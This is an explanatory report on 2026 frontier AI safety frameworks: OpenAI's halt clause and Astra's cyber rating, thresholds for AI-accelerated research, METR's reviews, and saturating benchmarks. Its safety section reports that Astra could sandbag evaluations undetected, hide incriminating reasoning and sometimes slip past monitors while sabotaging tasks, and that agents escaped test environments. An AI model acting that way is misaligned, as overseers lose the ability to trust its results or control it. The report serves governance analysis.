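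OpenAI set these aims without stating how many attacks may get through before prevention stops being robust, or how quickly staff must contain a model. In its published results, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. At Astra's rate, a person who made eight independent attempts would have about an even chance of getting at least one past the model, since 0.915⁸ is about 49%. OpenAI has further safeguards for this reason, including classifiers that monitor for abuse and stricter limits on suspicious accounts. It also restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them later to people who defend computer systems.

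The protections could interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate work if monitors mistook it for hacking or unauthorised behaviour, even if the task had nothing to do with security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A ChatGPT user could review the flagged action and continue, but the task would stop for companies that connect to the model through their own software.

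OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, reported that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But it was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without being detected, and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while sabotaging a task.

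This weakens the safeguards somewhat, because monitoring is OpenAI's second line of defence if alignment fails. It also weakens the good results, including the model's perfect score on the cheating test, because a model that can hide its intentions when told to might also do so without being told. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and thinks this limits the problem to simpler tasks. It said it would keep investigating, and released the model the same day.

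### Whether OpenAI complied

On 1 September OpenAI wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release" under the framework. This statement about release doesn't address the halt clause, which applies to development. OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September don't mention the clause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the framework as the reason OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, but the clause requires it to halt development.

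On a narrow reading, OpenAI complied with the clause, which applies to models that have reached Critical. OpenAI did not decide that Astra had reached Critical until 1 September, and by then it had specified its safeguards. For a model that it forecasts will reach Critical, OpenAI requires additional protection during development but no halt, and it added that protection on 7 August.

OpenAI's actions are harder to reconcile with the plain meaning of "halt further development". Confirming the rating did not make Astra more dangerous, so if it was Critical on 1 September, it had very probably been Critical on 7 August, and part of its development had continued in between. OpenAI also restarted its large run for future versions of Astra four days before it published the safeguards. It said the new requirements were in place by then, and the framework does not require it to publish them first.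 But when the run resumed, outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had specified any safeguards.

The narrow reading would also set a bad precedent. If a company can keep developing a model while it only suspects a Critical ability, it has a reason to test slowly. OpenAI did not obviously exploit this, as it announced its suspicion within a day and tightened security at once. Another company, or OpenAI under closer competition, might take longer to do either.

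AI Lab Watch had doubted from the start that the framework would constrain OpenAI much. It did not expect the company's safety group or board to prevail if they objected to a decision by the leadership. The Astra case doesn't settle this, because nothing suggests that they objected. The case fits the more modest complaint that OpenAI decides for itself what is sufficient. Within four weeks, the company assessed the model, wrote the standard, judged that Astra met it and released the product. OpenAI said on 7 August that it would have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model's abilities, but it made the decision itself.

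It is unclear whether a breach of the halt clause could lead to a fine under SB 53, because OpenAI addresses that law mainly through its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI says applies only the "relevant parts" of its approach. On 18 November California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). If the state wins the court order it wants, a judge will decide on some of the safeguards that OpenAI has so far chosen for itself.

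### The rewrite that has not appeared

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would change the *Preparedness Framework* to bring its new safeguards together and better reflect the abilities of future models. Six weeks later, it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices" for training. OpenAI described its safeguards in November, but by early December it had not published a new version of the *Preparedness Framework*.

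The length of the uncovered period depends on what counts as a revision. Astra had the ability by 6 August at the latest, and OpenAI published safeguards for it 26 days later, which is very quick compared with any law or agency guidance. But the Critical tier in the framework itself is still blank after four months, so staff and outsiders have to piece the current rules together from a series of announcements. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, were also Critical in cybersecurity, so the emergency arrangement for one model has become routine.

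Accounts also differ on whether OpenAI still has a team to do this work. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, just before the Astra finding. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Why one company rewrote and the other stopped

Wording only partly explains why the two policies fared so differently. Both companies had said, or strongly implied, that they would stop at a level they had not written, and both had kept an exception in case rivals acted recklessly. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause when it had not yet reached its top tier. OpenAI had also expected to revise its framework in time but didn't, so it still had its halt clause when Astra's results came in.

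Much of the difference probably comes from how hard it was for each company to leave the tier again. Anthropic had tied level 4 to security against hostile states, which it came to think it could not achieve alone, so a pause might have lasted for years. OpenAI had attached no particular safeguard to Critical, so it could end its halt by writing a standard, and it wrote one that it was able to meet within weeks. Anthropic had rejected a similar approach when it declined to make the requirements for levels 4 and 5 easy to meet.

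If a company sets very demanding requirements for a tier in advance, it has a strong reason to change the policy before a model reaches that tier, or to avoid concluding that one has. If it can choose the requirements afterwards, it can more easily be honest about the model's ability, as OpenAI was, but the safeguards may be whatever it can finish before the release. In August, the clause still gave staff who wanted more time a written reason to ask for it, and it prevented OpenAI from treating the Critical rating as a mere label.

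Outsiders had more opportunity to respond to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Anthropic published its reasons before any model required the decision, and Williams and Freund could examine the new text, change their minds and recommend improvements. OpenAI published its Critical safeguards two days before Astra's release, which left almost no time for anyone to find flaws in them.

OpenAI has not published a safeguards standard for its Critical tiers in biological and chemical weapons and in self-improvement. Its September safeguards cover only hacking, so the instruction to halt still applies in the other two areas. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra was already one level below Critical in both.

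## Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

NIST's 2024 guidance left out AI systems that do AI research, along with other risks NIST considered speculative. In November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its own threshold for this capability. No other capability in these documents has moved so far from speculation to a decision companies now face. OpenAI and Anthropic had both set thresholds for it in advance, and their main difficulty has been telling whether they have reached them.

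The danger comes from a feedback loop. If models do more of the work of building better models, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, and safeguards that once took a year to prepare might have to be ready in a month. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors without people directing each step.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

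OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* set two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the one called High if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI then requires stronger security. By November 2026, it was treating GPT-6.2 Astra as High.

A model that meets either of two criteria reaches Critical, the level that triggers the instruction to halt development. OpenAI calls the first a leading indicator, which gives advance warning, and describes it only as "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The second is a lagging indicator, which shows a change that has already happened. To meet it, the model must cause a generational improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example of a generational improvement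 is the step from o1 to o3, which would take about four weeks at that speed.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that both indicators would trigger too late. If "several months" means six, and development stays at exactly five times the 2024 pace, OpenAI would make 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it had to halt. If each generation of models takes four weeks, six or seven generations would fit into those six months.

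Thirty months is a low estimate, because the pace would first have to climb to five times the original and would probably keep climbing. If it doubles every six months, total progress after *t* months, measured in months at the original pace, is 6 × (2^(*t*/6) − 1) / ln 2.

| Event | Months since the pace began to rise | Pace by then | Progress by then, at the original pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace reaches twice the original | 6 | 2× | 9 months |
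| Pace reaches five times the original | 14 | 5× | 35 months |
| Pace has stayed at five times or more for six months | 20 | 10× | 78 months |

In this example, OpenAI would have to halt after six and a half years' worth of progress, when it was making almost another year's worth every month.

The post also objects that OpenAI certifies the result itself. In the system card for GPT-5.5, the document OpenAI published on that model's tests, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator. OpenAI also does not define a generational improvement or say how to compare releases. The post cites the threefold uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of how fast training methods improve, and suggests that a fivefold speed-up lasting a few months might fall within the measurement error. That objection is stronger against Anthropic's threshold, which is only a twofold speed-up.

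OpenAI's approach has some advantages. A halt is expensive, so a company will want strong evidence before ordering one, and several months of sustained speed are good evidence because they are unlikely to come from one lucky discovery. The leading indicator could also trigger first and give extra warning. But that warning might be short, because a model that outperforms human research scientists could presumably bring about the fivefold pace soon afterwards.

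*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes a replacement based on METR's "time horizon", which is the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. OpenAI would halt when an independent body found that the time horizon had passed two months, roughly what a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. This line would be much easier to check than "superhuman", but it would still depend on METR being able to measure such long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

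### Anthropic's changing threshold

Anthropic has revised its threshold several times. In March 2025 it split an earlier version into two levels, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5.

| Policy | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Version 2.1, March 2025, lower level | AI can fully automate entry-level AI research work |
| Version 2.1, upper level | AI can dramatically accelerate "effective scaling" |
| Version 3.0, February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
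| Version 3.1, April 2026 | AI doubles the pace of progress in aggregate AI capabilities |
| July 2026 revision | A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubled pace that AI plausibly helped to cause |

Effective scaling means growth in training compute, with better methods counted as additional compute. Anthropic estimated that it averaged about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so two years of growth at that rate in a single year would be an increase of more than a thousandfold.

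The April change is more significant than it looks. Readers had pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic replied that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities. A calculation by Ajeya Cotra of METR, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), helps show how far apart these meanings are. Capabilities improve through both greater training compute and better methods. If each contributes half, and compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since (1 + 3) / (1 + 1) = 2.

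Developing better methods takes compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two matter equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Tripling that pace then takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for some uncertainty about the first step, she estimates a range of four to nine times.

In April, Anthropic ruled out reading the threshold as a doubling of researchers' productivity. Under the model, that doubling would make methods improve √2, or about 1.4, times as fast, and overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. A company using the rejected reading would therefore have declared the threshold met much sooner. The equal weights are assumptions, but the gap remains large under any weights that make compute important.

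The July 2026 revision added conditions to the doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic compares its pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without that help. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that continuing the trend would bring still greater acceleration.

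The baseline makes the threshold harder to meet than it might appear. If the fastest human-driven period was 1.5 times as fast as the long-run average, Anthropic would need to reach three times that average. But the words "observe or expect" let Anthropic act on a forecast. If it instead had to measure a full year at twice the pace, 24 months' worth of progress would occur before the threshold triggered, which is not much better than OpenAI's 30 months.

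### Anthropic's evidence from February to August 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of the two 2025 levels, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took judgements "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the level would have required Anthropic to describe the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 regardless of its decision on the threshold. This was a good solution because the safety work no longer depended on a difficult judgement about the threshold.

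Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its policy, replacing both levels, and issued the first of its regular Risk Reports. It judged the risk of catastrophe from automated research to be very low. In a review that May, METR (2026) agreed, based on other evidence that included its own tests, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not support the judgement. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model, and METR criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before it automated the whole job, a possibility that Anthropic had missed in its argument.

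Fortune (2026) reported that by June, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote at the time that recursive self-improvement had not been reached but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". An eightfold rise in code can bring much less than a doubling of progress, partly because extra code can be of little value and partly for the reasons in Cotra's model.

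Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research as low. It said AI was making the company's research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, and that the company's models did not meet the threshold. According to Webull, Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered improvements.

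*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public text with the private version that Anthropic showed to METR, in which Anthropic was less sure. Its central estimate there was just below two. It thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The reviewers agreed in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which they described as an early warning. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not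 crossed it.

The two findings are consistent because an early-warning threshold should trigger while risk is still low. The public wording is harder to defend: "Not yet by a factor of 2" was probably true, but a reader would not have guessed that the company's own estimate was so close to the threshold.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's review was part of a larger inquiry into how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff had access to internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

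The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised if the speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
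|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the index | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With models from other developers included | 1.4× |

The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the pace may or may not have doubled. Bot Mutiny also gives two possible explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

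Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If the contributions simply add up, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, rather than 2 times.

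Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. That is a fair concern for anyone worried about acceleration, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word about whether acceleration was attributable to AI, which is the condition that matters most.

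LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the data in the public chart also fit a single large jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Anthropic had attributed the gains it could identify in the first Mythos model to human research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue for a one-off jump, but thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out. dprkay's reading also includes some acceleration, so the two disagree mainly about how much.

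Cotra, who had not worked on the inquiry or seen the unredacted report, concluded from the redacted version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She also estimated that researchers must by then be getting about ten times as much done, because discoveries become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic staff informally reported a twelvefold gain, but this gives her estimate only limited support. METR had criticised Anthropic's survey in May, partly because people are poor at answering such questions.

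### Anthropic's November determination

Anthropic was preparing to go public during the same weeks, and American companies that do so must describe the risks to investors. Zinner traces one paragraph through three versions of Anthropic's prospectus.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
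| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

Anthropic said it based the November determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

Both statements can be true, because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about the company. Suppose Anthropic measured its pace with Mythos 5.2 at 1.8 times the baseline and expected its next model to raise that to 2.3. Mythos 5.2 would not have met the threshold, but Anthropic would "expect" a doubling, which is enough under the July policy. Mythos 5.2 also did not seem close to meeting the threshold the other way, by replacing the whole research staff.

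Acting on a forecast avoids the delay that critics find in OpenAI's rule. By the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research that produced those scores is finished. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", and it had missed an acceleration before. But nobody outside Anthropic can test the forecast. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its redactions also prevented METR from publishing the forecasts METR had seen.

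The announcement also appeared in an odd place, a draft prospectus, and Zinner found no separate notice of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies have legal reasons to avoid omitting risks from a prospectus, so the statement may have been plainer there than it would have been in a voluntary policy. But few people who follow AI safety would think to compare successive drafts of a securities filing.

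### What the determination requires

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop or slow down. Its policy sets out plans, most of which are goals on its roadmap. Besides the central records of AI development work, the plans include ambitious security research and regular assessments of its models' alignment. These assessments will use adversarial tests and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Anthropic will describe its progress in Risk Reports, which are subject to outside review.

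The plan to keep central records responds to a danger that Anthropic warned investors about. As Claude takes over more of the company's work, the company may lose sight of processes that then become difficult for any person or group to understand and control. A complete record would help only if the AI systems that search it are reliable.

Anthropic says of its more demanding recommendations to the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In 2025, the upper research level required at least level 4 security, but a similar threshold now triggers no such requirement. In the November filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more.

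OpenAI's threshold would trigger very late and carries a severe consequence. Anthropic's can trigger on a forecast, and its consequences are mild, which probably made it easier for Anthropic to declare the threshold met. The declaration has some value as a warning to governments and competitors. According to FutureSearch, Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists neither of the company's critical levels for AI research as reached.

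### The pause reported on 30 November

Twenty days after the determination, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that journalists described as announcing either a pause in releases or a delay in training. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a delay in training. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Anthropic had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more.

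A pause in general release need not slow research, because the acceleration that METR studied comes from Anthropic's own use of its models, which can continue. Delaying pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, would postpone the next model that could speed up research further. When research moves at twice its old pace, a six-week delay is equivalent to about three months of earlier progress, although staff can keep improving their methods during the delay.

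The policy did not require either measure. In April Anthropic had clarified that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. The pause addresses a concern that also motivated the threshold, but the threshold's wording does not require the pause, and Anthropic can end it without showing that anything has changed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's actions as first steps towards laws he would like to see. He proposes five principles, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but argues that developers should slow down enough to proceed safely.

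*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the fear that investors will punish any company that slows down. Nolan also reports that Anthropic was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates, which may have influenced the timing of the pause.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

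OpenAI's threshold was also tested when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published data on pretraining loss on 22 November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before developers refine it with reinforcement learning. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI tested on the same sample of its own code.

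Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the second rate held until November, OpenAI made as much progress in those nine months as it would have made in more than five years at the old rate.

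On this measure, OpenAI had exceeded five times its earlier pace for longer than "several months". But reaching Critical also requires that a model caused the speed-up, which the measure does not show. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation that does not depend on help from AI. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. On this account, the earlier period was unusually slow and the later one is partly catching up. gw presents this as the default explanation but does not claim to be certain of it.

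Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two capability indices show no sudden break like the one in OpenAI's loss data. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized in a research note on 5 December that this could be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. METR had reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

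OpenAI's staff could therefore find that development since February had been seven times as fast as before, or that its pace had hardly changed, depending on how they measured a "generational model improvement". The framework does not specify a measure.

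## Evaluation suites that run out of hard tasks

Staff who apply a capability threshold need tests that can detect when a model has reached it. A test suite cannot measure ability beyond its hardest task, so the people who choose that task also decide which abilities to leave out. This exclusion is easy to overlook because nobody has to write it down, and it makes little difference until models solve nearly every task. The suite is then saturated, meaning that scores are too high to show how models differ or where their abilities end.

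### Passing and failing a rule-out test

Most tests for dangerous capabilities are rule-out tests, which evaluators use to show that a model lacks an ability. They usually test only one part of the ability, because testing all of it would be illegal, dangerous or very slow. For example, someone making a biological weapon needs to know the right procedures, work out why an experiment failed and handle the material. A model that can't answer questions about the procedures probably can't guide a novice through the whole job, but answering them all shows that it has only one of the things the job requires. Hacking is a partial exception, because experts can have a model attack real software and see whether it succeeds, as they did with OpenAI's Astra.

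When a model fails a test, that is good evidence that it lacks the capability being tested only if the testers drew out its best performance. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had not used basic techniques for doing this, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

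Small suites also measure success rates imprecisely. If a model fails all 20 tasks of one kind, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who tried ten times would have a 78% chance of at least one success. Lowering the upper limit from 14% to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

### METR's time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model completes half the time. METR argued that AI agents seem to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for any single step.

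METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Most tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays skilled professionals to do the same tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task six times, about 1,000 runs in total, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

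Long tasks are expensive to time this way. If three people attempted a 40-hour task at $100 an hour, METR would pay $12,000 to time it, and it would pay anyone who failed just as much without getting a time. Automatic scoring also rules out work with no agreed right answer, such as choosing what to research next.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from almost 100% success on very short tasks to almost zero on very long ones. The curve uses the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten to twenty. If *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* is the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is:

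1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

When *t* equals *h*, the predicted success rate is one half. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and an 80% success rate on 49-minute tasks. Those two points imply a steepness of about 0.77. The curve then predicts 77% success on a one-hour task and 16% on a 40-hour task.

GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks near that length. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that its contractors know nothing about a project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

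### Why the curve loses its upper limit

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take 16 hours, and a model solves all 20 of them. If its true success rate on such tasks is *p*, the chance of 20 successes is *p*²⁰, which is below 5% when *p* is below about 86%. If the 20 tasks are a fair sample, the result supports a success rate above about 86% on 16-hour tasks, at 95% confidence, but it doesn't show how often the model would succeed on tasks that take a month.

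A fitted curve still produces a number for longer tasks. The table below gives the chance of the same 20 successes under different horizons, with the steepness set at 1.

| Assumed horizon | Predicted success on a 16-hour task | Chance of solving all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 50% | 1 in a million |
| 64 hours | 80% | 1% |
| 160 hours (four working weeks) | 91% | 15% |
| 1,600 hours (about ten months) | 99% | 82% |
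| 16,000 hours (about eight years) | 99.9% | 98% |

Longer horizons always fit the data better, so the data give a lower limit on the horizon but no upper limit. The lower limit depends on how steep the curve is, which METR cannot estimate for a model with no failures. The 86% rate implies a horizon of at least 99 hours with a steepness of 1, or at least about 170 hours with Opus 4.5's gentler curve.

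Statisticians can prevent runaway estimates with regularisation, a mathematical penalty on extreme curves, but the penalty influences the estimate more when there are fewer failures. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less (METR, 2026). METR also found that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as the suite saturated.

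The loss of an upper limit is already visible in METR's data, as Metavert reports them:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

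The upper end of the interval is about twice the central estimate for Opus 4.5 and about five times the central estimate for Opus 4.6. The 80% horizons are less uncertain because they fall among shorter tasks, of which the suite has more. These horizons also rose much less between the two models.

### How long METR's suite lasted

Test designers have to guess how good models will be when a suite comes into use. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best model's time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour time horizon estimated for Opus 4.6 literally, but the model could solve most of the suite's longest software tasks at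 least some of the time.

METR had already expanded the suite once, but its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes the expanded version as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The page's update log had no later entry when Metavert checked it on 6 October.

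Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new suite on 20 November. Its longest tasks take people far longer than the old suite's did, and recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week (Faisal 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it more than tripled between the May notice and the November update, a period in which OpenAI had to decide whether Astra was Critical.

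Most of the new suite's human completion times are estimates, and few of its tasks call for judgement. In one that does, models designed AI evaluations and METR staff scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. But the scores are rising. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below" it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

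Two outside analyses help show which parts of METR's time-horizon measure are reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the analysis was varied. The horizons were less stable. METR counts only successful human attempts, and taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test whether longer tasks are steadily harder for AI. It found that between two and 30 minutes, a task's length made almost no difference to its difficulty. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

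The trend is more reliable than any single time horizon, but safety decisions usually concern a single model. In November 2025 METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on earlier models, for both automated AI research and models that copy themselves. It cited a time horizon of two hours and 42 minutes and an upper limit of about six hours. This was a good argument for ruling out these risks, because a model that usually fails at a week's work is unlikely to run a research programme. A year later METR (2026) thought it "unlikely" that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain about this. To judge how far the model had advanced, METR relied mainly on one optimisation task and on what Anthropic had told it in a questionnaire and an interview.

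### Other tests that filled up

General tests of knowledge and skill have followed a similar course. After models saturated MMLU, a set of exam questions, its lead author Dan Hendrycks helped write a harder set called Humanity's Last Exam. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that the best model scored 13.4% when the exam came out in early 2025, and that Gemini 3.1 scored 44.7% about a year later.

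Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose faster. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The index still has plenty of room for higher scores, but perhaps not for long. If the odds of success keep growing at the same rate, the best agent will pass 90% in about ten months. That projection depends heavily on one model's score, since Anthropic's table gives about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

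SWE-bench Verified shows that a test can run out of hard tasks while scores are still well below 100%. It has 500 problems from real software projects, and a model solves a problem if its code passes tests the model hasn't seen. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after experts had screened the problems for fairness. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to do such work unaided was a key part of the "Medium" level for model autonomy in the company's safety framework.

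The best score on SWE-bench Verified then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model often failed. It reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that 59.4% had serious flaws. Some hidden tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

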